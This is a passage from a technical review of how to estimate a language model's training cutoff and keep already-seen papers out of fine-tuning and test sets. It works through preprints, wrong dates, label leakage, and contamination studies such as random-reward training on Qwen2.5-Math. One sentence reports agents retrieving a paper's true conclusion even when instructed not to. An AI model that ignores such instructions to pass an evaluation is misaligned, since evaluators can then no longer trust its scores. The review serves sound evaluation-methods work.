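3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that they run from 0 to 1, and read off the month with the lowest value.

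That month is the effective cutoff. The low point can be broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating the cutoff as a distribution over time. The results held up with as few as 100 pages of text.

News articles mostly stay as first published, so "Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" compared different articles from each month instead of versions of the same article. It used 500 *New York Times* articles a month, from January 2016 to July 2020. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, perplexity rose on articles from around that time. This method is closer to what a team would do with a journal.

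On Wikipedia, the method worked well for models trained on the Pile, an open corpus that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. These models had the lowest perplexity on versions from that month. But RedPajama, a model whose corpus contains a copy from March 2023, had the lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes by searching almost 4 trillion tokens of open training data for text resembling their Wikipedia pages and matching each hit to the closest monthly version of the page.

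Adding recent web crawls to a corpus also adds a lot of old text, because new crawls contain many old pages. A crawl from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. In RedPajama's corpus, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents came from versions before 2023.

The other is that developers fail to remove near-duplicates. Two copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers can both pass the filter, as can successive versions of a page. The developers of FalconRW blocked wikipedia.org, but the model still best matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

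In the RedPajama case, the training data included the 2023 copy, but older copies outnumbered it. The lowest point of the curve shows which version dominates the data, so a team choosing papers cannot use it to tell which version entered last.

The news variant has a similar weakness. Suppose ten of a month's 500 articles were in the training data and therefore had the lowest perplexities. Dropping the lowest 2.5% removes about twelve articles, so the average would exclude all ten.

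### Questions about dated events

The perplexity method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *LLMLagBench* needs only the model's answers to questions. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft roughly 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week of news. Each question is about something nobody could have known before the news reported it, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024.

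Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83). Pęzik and colleagues then sorted the scores by date and ran a changepoint algorithm called PELT, which divides a series wherever its average shifts enough to justify another segment. They counted refusals separately, because developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared date, even if their training data covers those events.

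As one would expect, Grok 4 averages 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff its developer states, and then drops in two steps, the second at the start of January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, whose developer states a cutoff of January 2025, has two drops much further apart. Its average is 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, while its refusals rise from 29% to 47% and then 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to separate stages of training, with a large first stage that ended in early 2023 and later training on less data.

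Eleven of the 35 models, from nine developers, have an early drop in February 2023 followed by a later one. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. Harder questions from that month on, or thinner coverage in web crawls that all nine developers use, would better explain the shared date.

Google DeepMind's warning about Gemini 3.7 Flash shows that partial cutoffs exist. OLMo 2 provides more direct evidence because its training data is public. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether the model continues phrases like "In 2022 there" with a past-tense verb or a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense becomes the less likely choice as the model's implied current year. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that year was 2022 after the first stage of pretraining and 2024 after the second. Counts of the same phrases in the training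 data gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

### How far the methods disagree

The verb-tense method can also estimate cutoffs. It missed the known end of the training data by about 10 months on average across 13 pretrained models, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method on Wikipedia. Adding the month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of that error came from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose cutoff the method estimated as January 2029. The other twelve models were off by just under five months on average.

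*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measures the cutoff on the task the model will be used for, here reading monthly economic data. The test gives the model only a date and asks 20 times what happened next. The effective cutoff is the last month for which the model's rate of recalling an outcome exceeds 0.1. Jia leaves the cutoff undefined for three small models whose recalled outcomes were no better than guesses. For the other twelve, it ranged from December 2023 to October 2025.

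Seven of these twelve models have an official cutoff date. The measured cutoff was three to eight months early for five of them, exact for one and a month late for one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was four months before the reliable knowledge cutoff and nine months before the end of the training data. Changing the threshold moved most measured cutoffs by no more than a month, but it moved one by up to nine months. Changing the randomness of the sampling moved another by four months.

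Llama 3.1, with a stated cutoff of December 2023, has been through all four methods:

| Method | Size | Effective cutoff | Months before stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia versions | 8B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Verb tense, with month | 8B | April 2023 | 8 |
| News questions | 8B | March 2023 | 9 |
| News questions (last drop) | 70B | September 2023 | 3 |
| Recall of economic outcomes | 70B | December 2023 | 0 |

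These dates differ by more than four years, though the developer states the same cutoff for both sizes. An effective cutoff is therefore meaningful only alongside the subject tested and the method used. News questions may also be a poor guide to a model's knowledge of scientific papers, because about ten outlets covered each story in *LLMLagBench*, whereas a routine paper may appear online only as an abstract and a PDF.

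### An early effective cutoff does not make later papers safe

For gpt-oss-120b, *LLMLagBench* finds a single drop in September 2023, while *Re-Search* lists the developer's date as June 2024. Using papers from the nine months in between is risky, because OpenAI's date implies that the company collected data from those months. The model's poor answers about that period show only that the data was too sparse, or too rarely repeated, for it to answer questions about the news.

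Training data is normally somewhat sparse for the months just before a cutoff, because people keep writing about a month's events and findings for years. A corpus collected in June contains much less about that May than about the previous May. The papers from those last months may still be in the corpus, particularly if the developer deliberately collects academic PDFs.

A test such as *LLMLagBench* would probably miss this kind of exposure. It has about 30 questions a month, so a model that had learned 5% of a month's stories would get one or two right from memory. Pęzik and colleagues found that one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) from after its cutoff, through lucky guesses or grading errors, so one or two extra correct answers would not stand out.

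Jia, by contrast, argues that a split between training and test data is safe only when judged against the cutoff measured for the task. That is reasonable when a model is used without further training, since knowledge it can't recall won't help it much. But a team that fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on papers from the nine doubtful months could mistake easier recall of what the model had already learned for new knowledge.

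An effective cutoff later than the stated one should be taken more seriously than an earlier one. A model that reliably answers questions about events after its stated cutoff has probably trained on text from after that date. OpenAI states a cutoff of September 2021 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but *LLMLagBench* finds a second drop in April 2022, so the model retained some knowledge of the seven months between. DeepSeek V4-Flash has a measured cutoff of July 2025, two months after the date in DeepSeek's summary.

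Post-training on newer data is one way a model can learn about work published after its stated cutoff, which may not cover that stage. Li and colleagues, whose list of cutoffs the December 2026 calendar uses, warn that published dates do not rule out exposure through post-training. DeepSeek says its researchers write question-and-answer pairs for this stage and may base a few on what users typed. Anthropic (2026) lists user data and text written by other models among the training data of Claude Opus 5.5. If a model with a later cutoff writes some of the training text, it can pass on findings published after the corpus ends. Developers who fill in the EU template are asked to name the models that generated their synthetic data, so a team can at least look up those models' cutoffs.

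### Setting the cutoff and the buffer

It follows that measurements should only ever move $T$ later. A team can set

$$T = \max(T_{\text{stated}},\ T_{\text{measured}},\ T_{\text{post}}),$$

where $T_{\text{stated}}$ is the last day of the month the developer gives, $T_{\text{measured}}$ is the latest credible effective cutoff, and $T_{\text{post}}$ is the end of any post-training data that the stated date doesn't cover. If the developer publishes two dates, or two of its pages disagree, the later one is $T_{\text{stated}}$.

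Often nobody outside the developer knows $T_{\text{post}}$. If the developer also released the weights from before post-training, the team can fine-tune those and drop the term. Otherwise the safe value for $T$ is the release date of the weights. Pęzik and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a model behind an online service, because the developer can update the model after release.

The buffer $b$ then has to cover any remaining error in the cutoff and in the papers' dates. None of these studies derives a size for it, but they give some idea of how far the measured cutoff can fall after the stated one. The gap was one month for GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 3, two for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and seven for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A three-month buffer would have covered all of these except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

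A three-month buffer therefore seems reasonable if the developer clearly states when all of the model's training data ends. If the developer gives only a "knowledge cutoff" without naming a training stage, six months is safer but leaves considerably fewer months of papers for fine-tuning. In the December 2026 calendar, a six-month buffer would leave August as the only fine-tuning month for GLM 5.3, and April to August for Qwen3.8 27B.

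Even a six-month buffer would not cover a large later update. Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family, but Gemini 3.7 Flash has knowledge up to March 2026 in some domains. A team that knew only the family's cutoff would have needed a fourteen-month buffer, so it would do better to use the model's release date where it can.

For DeepSeek V4-Flash, the measured cutoff of July 2025 and a three-month buffer would allow papers from November 2025. DeepSeek released the weights on April 24, 2026, and using that date as $T$ would make the first usable papers almost six months later. The release date is probably still the better choice here, because the only date from the developer covers "some" of the data, and the measured cutoff is based on economic outcomes, which are weak evidence of whether the model has read a journal. The release date also allows a shorter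 buffer, since the buffer would only have to cover errors in the papers' dates.

### What an open corpus allows

A team can check many of these guesses if the training data is public. Cheng and colleagues could explain RedPajama's early effective cutoff only because they could count the versions of each page in its corpus. They also tried their method on closed models, but left those results out of the main text because they couldn't verify them. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that open models gave the researchers confidence about what was or wasn't in the training data.

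With an open corpus, a team can also count the text from its own field by date, since coverage of that field may end well before the stated cutoff. Better still, it can search the data from every training stage, including post-training, for each paper's title and a few distinctive sentences from its abstract, and drop the papers that turn up. This catches papers that the developer added late, which a count by month would probably miss. The search may miss paraphrases of a finding, so the team still needs the date rule, but it no longer has to rely on the developer's date alone.

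## How papers from after the cutoff can still be known to the model

Even if the team has the right cutoff for its base model and leaves a sensible buffer, a later paper's findings may still be available to the model. The team needs a separate check for each of three possible causes. The finding may have come out earlier in another form, the paper's record may carry a wrong date, or newer text may have reached the model during post-training, fine-tuning or the test.

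### Findings that came out before the paper

The date to compare with a model's training cutoff is the date a paper first became public, which may be earlier than its journal publication date. Suppose a journal publishes an article in June 2026 that was posted as a preprint in October 2025. GLM 5.3's training data may run to the end of January 2026, so it could include the preprint, which had been online for three months by then. Li and colleagues used first public dates for their biomedical benchmark, BioStudyBench, checking preprint servers, journals' online-first dates and print issues. This excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

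Databases don't always link an article to its preprint, so it helps to compare the texts too. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* tests whether models can pick a paper's author from five candidates. Its preprint filter allowed for small changes in wording, but it covered only arXiv preprints from before 2024 and could miss those on bioRxiv, SSRN or personal pages. A manual audit of 200 papers found one such case (0.5%), but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8%, or about 330 of the 12,000 papers in the analysis. The study describes the audit as looking for versions from before 2023, which, taken literally, leaves out preprints that appeared outside arXiv during 2023.

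More seriously, the filter may have used the wrong date. The study uses 2023 as the cutoff year for both its models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but Konan and colleagues give December 2024 for Qwen2.5. If the later date is right, the 2024 papers fall inside Qwen2.5's training period, and removing those with 2023 preprints does little to exclude papers the model may have seen. Any error seems to have made little difference here, since Qwen2.5 picked the right author for 42% of papers and Llama 3 for 40%.

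Another safeguard is to repeat the test on later papers only. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has three tasks built from 1,386 papers published from 2024 onward in 12 disciplines. Models had to find the earlier work that inspired each paper, compose its hypothesis, and pick the real hypothesis over alternatives. Several of the models had cutoffs during 2024, the latest in July, and three had no stated cutoff. Liu and colleagues therefore reran all three tasks on a subset of papers published after July 2024.

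On the first two tasks, no model's score moved by more than 1.5 points. On the third, nine of the eleven models improved, by up to 8 points, while DeepSeek-V3, which has no stated cutoff, fell by 4. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to normal sampling variation. Because so many models improved together, it seems more likely that the later papers were easier to rank, which could hide a small leak in the full set. The subset is also selected by publication date, so it would still include a September 2024 article with a 2023 preprint. A later subset works best with a preprint check.

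A finding can also be public before any version of the paper exists. Medical researchers may present their main result at a conference and post a results table in a trial registry a year before the article appears. Results can also appear on the front page of a code repository or in the description of a dataset. A registration without results is less serious because it reveals only the question. To catch these cases, the team can search for the trial's registration number, the dataset's accession number, the repository and the authors' conference abstracts. The date to compare with the cutoff is the earliest one on which any of these sources included the result.

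Published data can reveal a finding even if its authors never mentioned it in advance. One BioStudyBench task comes from an August 2026 paper that uses a 2023 national survey to estimate how many US adults with arthritis have moderate to severe joint pain. Statistical agencies often print such figures in their own reports, so BioStudyBench's screening instructions count a figure as recallable if the agency printed it before the cutoff. They also count a finding as recallable if its paper cites an earlier study with the same result.

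*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about benchmarks that only collect new texts, which may repeat old knowledge. It asks only about facts that have changed. It takes these from Wikidata, a public database of claims such as "Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain", many with start and end dates. It keeps a claim only if the last part changed after the model's cutoff, as when Messi moved to Inter Miami, and drops it if the change was later reversed.

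The equivalent for papers is to ask only about findings that earlier literature had not reported. This is harder to automate because no database records when each scientific finding was first reported. A fact's start date can also be later than the news of it. Messi announced his move in June 2023 and joined his new club in July, so the news could appear in training data that ends in June.

### Wrong dates and revised texts

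Some databases fill in January 1 when a bibliographic record lacks the month and day. Li and colleagues found such dates, including January 1, 2026, in the records their search tools returned.

The harm from a wrong date depends on what the team needs the paper for. A placeholder date of January 2026 makes an August 2026 paper look seven months older than it is. If the team is looking for papers the model can't have read, it may drop this one by mistake and lose a little data. If the paper has to be older than the test period, because it will go into the fine-tuning set or a search tool, the placeholder lets through a paper that may contain test answers. Print dates cause the opposite error, because an article that went online in November 2025 may carry the date of the January 2026 issue.

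Storing the earliest and latest possible dates for each paper, $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$, is safer. A paper that must be unseen then needs $t_{\min} > T + b$, and a paper that must precede a test starting on day $s$ needs $t_{\max} < s$. If the only date available is January 1, 2026, the range is the whole of 2026. BioStudyBench's screening instructions similarly treat an exact January 1 date as a placeholder and rule out rating such a study as clearly suitable.

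A paper's text can also be newer than its recorded date. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* dates papers by first submission but acknowledges that the abstract may have changed since. If authors post a paper in June and add a new result in December, the record combines a June date with December text. The study recommends keeping each version's text along with its date. For arXiv papers, the team can download the version that was current on the split date, since arXiv keeps old versions.

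### Text from newer models

Setting $T$ late enough to cover post-training accounts for newer data that the developer added. But a team can also introduce later knowledge itself by having a newer model write its questions, summaries or labels. A question writer who has read the paper knows the answer and may reveal it through the wording. BioStudyBench's instructions ban result numbers, the paper's title and words such as "protective" from its questions. They also flag adjectives such as "elevated" and thresholds that the paper's authors chose from the data. In a question about whether patients with a blood marker above 3.7 fare worse, the odd threshold suggests that somebody found a difference there.

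*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot a weak experimental design in advance, so it needed research proposals without results. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn 1,099 ICLR conference submissions into proposals, telling it to leave out outcomes and phrases such as "outperforms". They then split each proposal into separate claims, searched the paper for supporting passages, and kept the proposal if at least 70% of its claims had support. This limits what Gemini can invent, but a leaked result would pass the check because the paper supports it. The team needs a separate check for results, such as having someone who hasn't read the paper mark any sentence that hints at the outcome.

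Synthetic fine-tuning texts can also expose the model to later papers. A newer model that paraphrases a January paper may add information from a September paper in its training data, and the September paper may be in the test. The team can avoid this by paraphrasing with a model whose cutoff falls before the test period. If that isn't possible, the team should check every claim in the paraphrase against the original paper and delete the unsupported ones.

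### Search tools that return later pages

If the model can search during the test, it can find papers published after its training cutoff. Telling it not to look up the answer doesn't reliably stop it. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation in which agents retrieved the true conclusion "even when instructed not to".

BioStudyBench disables web search and gives agents tools that search literature and data archives. The tools send the cutoff date with each query, recheck the dates of the returned records, and remove links to papers that cite a record. They also block the source paper's own identifiers and web pages. After each run, an audit looks up every identifier the agent came across or cited from memory and flags any paper that first became public after the cutoff. Identifiers cited from memory are especially informative because they may show that the model had read a paper dated after the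 cutoff.

The tools returned 8,071 records over 17,429 calls, none dated after the cutoff. This is good evidence that the filter worked on the recorded dates, but it doesn't cover pages whose owners edited them later without changing the date. Li and colleagues acknowledge that date filtering can't guarantee that every source is free of answers. If the fine-tuned model is supposed to answer from its weights, the simplest remedy is to turn search off.

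### Test answers in the fine-tuning set

Papers that report the same result as a test paper are harder to find and remove from the fine-tuning set than the test papers themselves. Of the 2,131 recent biomedical studies that Li and colleagues shortlisted, 462 used the American health survey NHANES and 201 used CHARLS, a Chinese survey of older adults. Two teams can easily publish the same association from the same survey a few months apart. If the split date falls between them, one paper goes into the fine-tuning set and the other into the test set, and a search for shared wording may not catch the overlap.

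The remedy is to group papers that use the same data to study the same question, and to keep each group on one side of the split. It's better to group by dataset, exposure and outcome, such as NHANES, magnesium and depression, than by dataset alone, which would tie together more than a fifth of the shortlisted studies. The same applies to the held-back papers in a knowledge experiment. If one of them shares a finding with a fine-tuning paper, its score will rise because of that overlap, and the team will underestimate how much the model learned.

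Labels can also contain test answers, and they are easy to overlook because they may be much newer than their examples. In IdeaForecastBench, the benchmark from *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, each test item is an episode with a topic and a cutoff date $t$. The forecaster reads the topic's papers up to $t$ and proposes five ideas. An idea counts as realized if a later paper carries it out closely enough. These target papers are dated after $t$ and no later than $e(t)$, the last day of the third month after the month of $t$. For a cutoff of July 1, 2024, they are dated from July 2 to October 31.

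The paper also describes a forecaster trained on episodes of this kind. To make the labels, GPT-5.4 reads the title and abstract of a target paper and extracts the direction it builds on, the kind of change it makes and the gap it addresses. A second training step rewards proposals that match target papers. A training episode dated June 1, 2024 therefore uses papers up to September 30. It looks older than a test episode dated July 1, but most of its label papers would also be that test's targets. To keep them apart, the training targets have to end before the test targets begin:

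$$e(t_{\text{train}}) \le t_{\text{test}}.$$

If the first test date is July 1, 2024, the last safe monthly training date is March 1, because its targets end on June 30. An audit that compared only episode dates would also have accepted the April, May and June training dates.

The paper says it lacks the training records needed to confirm this separation for the forecaster it tested, and that an audit must inspect the targets' dates and identifiers. The forecaster scored lower than its base model did with any of the five prompting methods, so a leak evidently didn't help it much, but its score is still hard to interpret. The problem arises whenever an outcome is known only later. For example, labeling a January 2025 paper by its citations up to January 2026 brings information from 2026 into the fine-tuning set.

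### Selecting papers by hindsight

Choosing training papers by citation count can leak information about the test period, even if the counts are never used as labels. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on the most cited papers of 2025, counts the citations in November 2026, and tests the model on forecasts about 2026. Many of the citing papers are from 2026, so the choice of training papers reflects what researchers worked on that year. The model can learn which topics became popular without seeing any test papers.

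Choosing test papers by later success causes a different error. A set of highly cited methods papers contains mostly ideas that worked, so a model that always predicts success will score well. The team can avoid both problems by using every paper a journal published in the period, or a random sample of them. If the team has to select by importance, it should count only citations that existed on the split date.

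### Separating leakage from good guessing

Journals also publish significant results more readily than null ones. A model can use this bias to guess results without having read any of the papers, and BioStudyBench shows how well such guessing can work.

Li and colleagues started with 404,019 PubMed records of papers first public between July and September 2026. Developers report cutoffs no later than June 2026 for the eight models under test. After filters removed reviews, editorials and case reports, GPT-6 Luna selected 2,131 studies that analyzed existing, obtainable data and made a single claim that a program could score. GPT-6 Sol then tried to predict each finding from a neutral question alone, and correctly predicted findings moved down the list. A further model review kept 35 studies, scientific checks left 33, and 25 of those had accessible data. One of the 25 papers appeared on July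 1, so the benchmark has almost no buffer for Claude Opus 5.5, whose stated cutoff is June.

Each model attempted every task three times with data and tools, and three times with only the question. It passed if its main estimate fell within the paper's 95% confidence interval. For findings reported only as associations, it had to match the direction and statistical significance. Without data, the models passed 24% to 51% of the tasks. With data and tools, they passed 56% to 95%, and the average gain was 47 points. The runs without data measure the combined effect of earlier exposure and guessing, but can't separate the two.

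GPT-6 Sol's predictions on the 2,131 studies help to separate them. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings and was unsure about the rest. Yet it matched the direction and significance of 83% of the non-null findings:

| Findings | Direction and significance matched |
|---|---|
| Non-null, all | 83% |
| Non-null, model reported no knowledge | 81% |
| Non-null, model unsure | 95% |
| Non-null, first public in July | 85% |
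| Non-null, first public in August | 82% |
| Non-null, first public in September | 83% |
| Null | 16% |

The match rate barely changes from July to September, although it should probably fall if leakage explained these matches, because later papers are further from the end of the training data. GPT-6 Sol also matched only 16% of null findings and predicted a significant effect for 61% of them, whereas a model that had memorized individual results should match null findings too. GPT-6 Sol did best on heavily studied sources, such as the US drug side-effect database FAERS (97%), and worst on genetic studies, whose methods vary more (62%).

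The findings are easy to guess. Only 101 of the 1,774 findings scored on direction and significance were null, so a model that always predicts a significant effect gets the significance right 94% of the time. It then has to guess only the direction, which background knowledge often suggests. Asking for a number makes guessing harder, but 52% of GPT-6 Sol's numerical guesses still fell within the paper's confidence interval.

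This is strong evidence that most of the matches came from good guessing. It doesn't rule out some leakage, since a model's self-reports are unreliable. The 95% on findings it was unsure about could reflect partial exposure or more familiar topics.

A high score on new papers doesn't prove that the base model has read them, since it may have guessed the findings. But findings the model can guess are also a poor test of whether fine-tuning taught it anything, so the test should include plenty of null and surprising results. If a fine-tuning team drops every finding the base model guesses, as BioStudyBench largely did, the remaining set no longer represents the literature, and the team should also report scores on the full set.

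### Assembling and splitting the papers

The checks fit into one procedure, which starts once the team has chosen its base model.

1. **Fix the dates.** Write down the cutoff $T$, the buffer $b$ and the split date $s$, which separates the fine-tuning papers from the held-back or test papers. The split date must fall after $T + b$, and only a skill experiment can use fine-tuning papers from before $T + b$.
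2. **Collect without hindsight.** Take every paper from the chosen source and period, or a random sample, and ignore citations and awards that came later.
3. **Resolve first public dates.** Look up each paper in at least two places, such as Crossref and Europe PMC, and check the preprint servers its field uses. Store the earliest and latest possible dates, and treat January 1 as unknown until another source confirms it.
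4. **Remove earlier versions and reports.** Compare titles and abstracts with preprints up to $T + b$, allowing for changes in wording. Search for registrations, conference abstracts, repositories and official reports that already gave the result. In a knowledge experiment, remove every paper whose finding was public by $T + b$. In a skill experiment, only the test papers have to pass this check.
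5. **Group related papers.** Put together papers that share a result, or that ask the same question of the same data. This includes versions with different titles and articles that split one study into parts.
6. **Split by time.** Assign papers by date, then look for groups that fall on both sides of $s$ and drop their members from one side. Apply the same rule to the labels, using the date of the newest information behind each label.
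7. **Write and screen the questions.** Give the writer only the paper, remove wording that hints at the result, and run the base model on the questions without any sources.
8. **Audit a sample by hand.** Search the web for about 200 of the remaining papers. If no earlier version turns up, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. If several do, go back to step 4 and find out what the automatic search missed.
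9. **Record what was excluded.** For each paper, save its identifier, all its dates, the version of the text, its group and the reason for keeping or dropping it, so that the team can redo the split if the developer corrects the cutoff.

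## What earlier exposure does to the result of fine-tuning

Careful selection reduces the number of papers that were already in the base model's training data, but some may remain. These can raise or lower the measured gain, depending on how well the model could recall them before fine-tuning.

### How a partly seen test distorts the gain

Let $k$ be the share of test questions whose answers the model met in earlier training. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be its accuracy on those questions before and after fine-tuning, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ its accuracy on the rest. The team measures

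$$G = k(r_1 - r_0) + (1 - k)(u_1 - u_0),$$

but it wants to know $u_1 - u_0$, the gain on questions whose answers the model had not seen. The error is

$$G - (u_1 - u_0) = k\bigl[(r_1 - r_0) - (u_1 - u_0)\bigr].$$

Exposure therefore inflates the measured gain if seen questions improve more than unseen ones, and shrinks it if they improve less. Suppose $k = 0.4$ and accuracy on unseen questions rises from 50% to 60%, so the correct gain is 10 points.

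| The model's memory of the seen answers | Seen questions | Unseen questions | Whole test | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, but not yet recalled | 50% → 90% | 50% → 60% | 50% → 72% | 22 points |
| Already recalled | 90% → 90% | 50% → 60% | 66% → 72% | 6 points |

Both experiments end at 72%, so their final scores don't distinguish them. The baseline doesn't help much either, because a model that has stored the answers but can't yet recall them starts at 50% on both seen and unseen questions, just as a model with no exposure would.

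*SCIENCEMETER* drops the questions that the base model already answers, but this only keeps the gain from looking too small. Even a few stored answers that the model can't yet recall would inflate the gain. With $k = 0.1$ and the same accuracies, they would add 3 points.

### An advantage that fades and then returns

Kocyigit and Yildirim deliberately created hidden exposure. They took two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and pretrained two versions of each model, each on a further 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For one version, they scattered five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school math problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks), through the first 2 billion tokens. They added no test items to the other version's data.

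The exposed model's score jumped when it trained on the test items, then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, it had almost no advantage over the clean model. Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both models on the benchmarks' separate training questions. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes several answers and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

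The exposed model was ahead again after either method, by more than 2 points in every comparison except Qwen2.5-0.5B after supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K. That model had the largest gap, 4 points, after reinforcement learning.

Each of these gaps is close to the noise. For two scores near 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The stronger evidence is that the gap appeared in both model families and both subjects. The released models may also have read these old benchmarks before the experiment began, which would probably make the gap smaller because both versions would share that exposure.

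A base model can therefore have a normal baseline score and still distort the measured effect of fine-tuning. A team that started from the exposed model would have credited fine-tuning with 2 to 4 points that came from the earlier leak. Every test item was exposed in that case, so at $k = 0.4$ the error would be only 1 or 2 points. It could be larger for a finding that many web pages repeat, or smaller because the exposed models were trained on the exact test questions in the exact test prompt, while a paper contains only the finding.

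For tests that had not leaked, Kocyigit and Yildirim used GSMPlus, which alters GSM8K's questions, and HumanEval, another set of Python tasks. Supervised fine-tuning increased the exposed model's advantage only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also gave it an advantage, though a smaller one, on the clean tests, perhaps because it had learned something general from the high-quality test items. That improvement is real but comes partly from the earlier exposure. A clean second test would therefore show the inflation after supervised fine-tuning, but only part of it after reinforcement learning.

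Larger models showed a bigger difference between the leaked and clean math tests after supervised fine-tuning, and a smaller one after reinforcement learning. These results come from only four models, none above 4 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the larger models many teams would fine-tune today.

The fading is well supported. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question could stop making a measurable difference after enough further training, provided the later text was new. But it counted leaked questions as forgotten once accuracy on them fell to the level of comparable unleaked ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim's exposed models had also reached about that point before fine-tuning brought the advantage back.

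Fine-tuning can make the result worse when earlier exposure was heavier. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added varying numbers of copies of the test portion of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on the training portion. With fewer than 10 copies, fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test, meaning that the models predicted the solutions better. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above that it raised the loss, which doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the heavily exposed models had memorized the solutions and fine-tuning disturbed that memory.

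Fine-tuning can also revive a model's memory of documents outside the fine-tuning set. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on Haruki Murakami's books, then tested how much the models could reproduce of 51 books by other authors, measured as the share of each book covered by reproduced runs of at least five words. Across these tests and others within a single author's work, that share was 2.5 to more than 15 times as high as for the ordinary chat version of GPT-4o. Some of the increase may come from undoing the chat model's training against reciting books. The result still makes the risk of using held-back papers as a control more concrete. If fine-tuning revives the model's memory of those papers, a team will overestimate the effect of general practice and subtract too much.

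Leaks in the fine-tuning set can do far more damage than early exposure. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six benchmarks to 10,000 clean training examples. The model trained on this mix averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for one trained on 15,000 clean examples. The models and tests differ from Kocyigit and Yildirim's, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, but a team with limited time should probably check its fine-tuning set first.

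### Gains from random rewards

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a released model whose training data nobody outside the developer has seen. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem in several math tests and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
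| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and AMC and AIME are American math competitions. The two tests on which Qwen reproduced nothing came out after its release in September 2024, so it was almost certainly trained on many of the older problems.

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The chat version of Llama is a better comparison, because this version answered only 1.6% correctly even when it saw the full problems. The chat version scored 43.6% on full problems and 15.0% on shortened ones, keeping about a third of its score, while Qwen went from 72.2% to 53.6%, keeping about three quarters.

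Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on such tests even when its rewards were random. Reinforcement learning on math normally gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. With random rewards, a coin flip decides, so they contain no information about mathematics. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect. Random rewards clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but they barely improved or even lowered the score of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

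Much of the rise had to do with the prompt. Wu and colleagues started from a base model without chat training, and testing it in the official chat format lowered its MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 50.6%. During reinforcement learning, the model mostly recovered the score it could already reach without that format. A team could therefore have raised the score by about 20 points by changing only the prompt. Before fine-tuning, it should try several prompts on the base model and use the best score as its baseline.

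The chat format seems to have both hidden memorized answers and hampered problem solving in general. On the shortened MATH-500 problems, where memory matters most, it cut Qwen's accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%, a much steeper fall than on the full problems. But it also cut the MinervaMath score from 14.7% to 9.2%, even though Qwen could complete almost none of those problems from their first 60%. So a rise in score after training with random rewards does not by itself prove memorization.

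Wu and colleagues tested the effect on unseen material by writing a program that generates random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps of calculation and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step expressions. Because the exact answers have many decimals, an answer received a higher reward the closer it was to the correct value. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model, and its score passed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, which faded on ten-step expressions.

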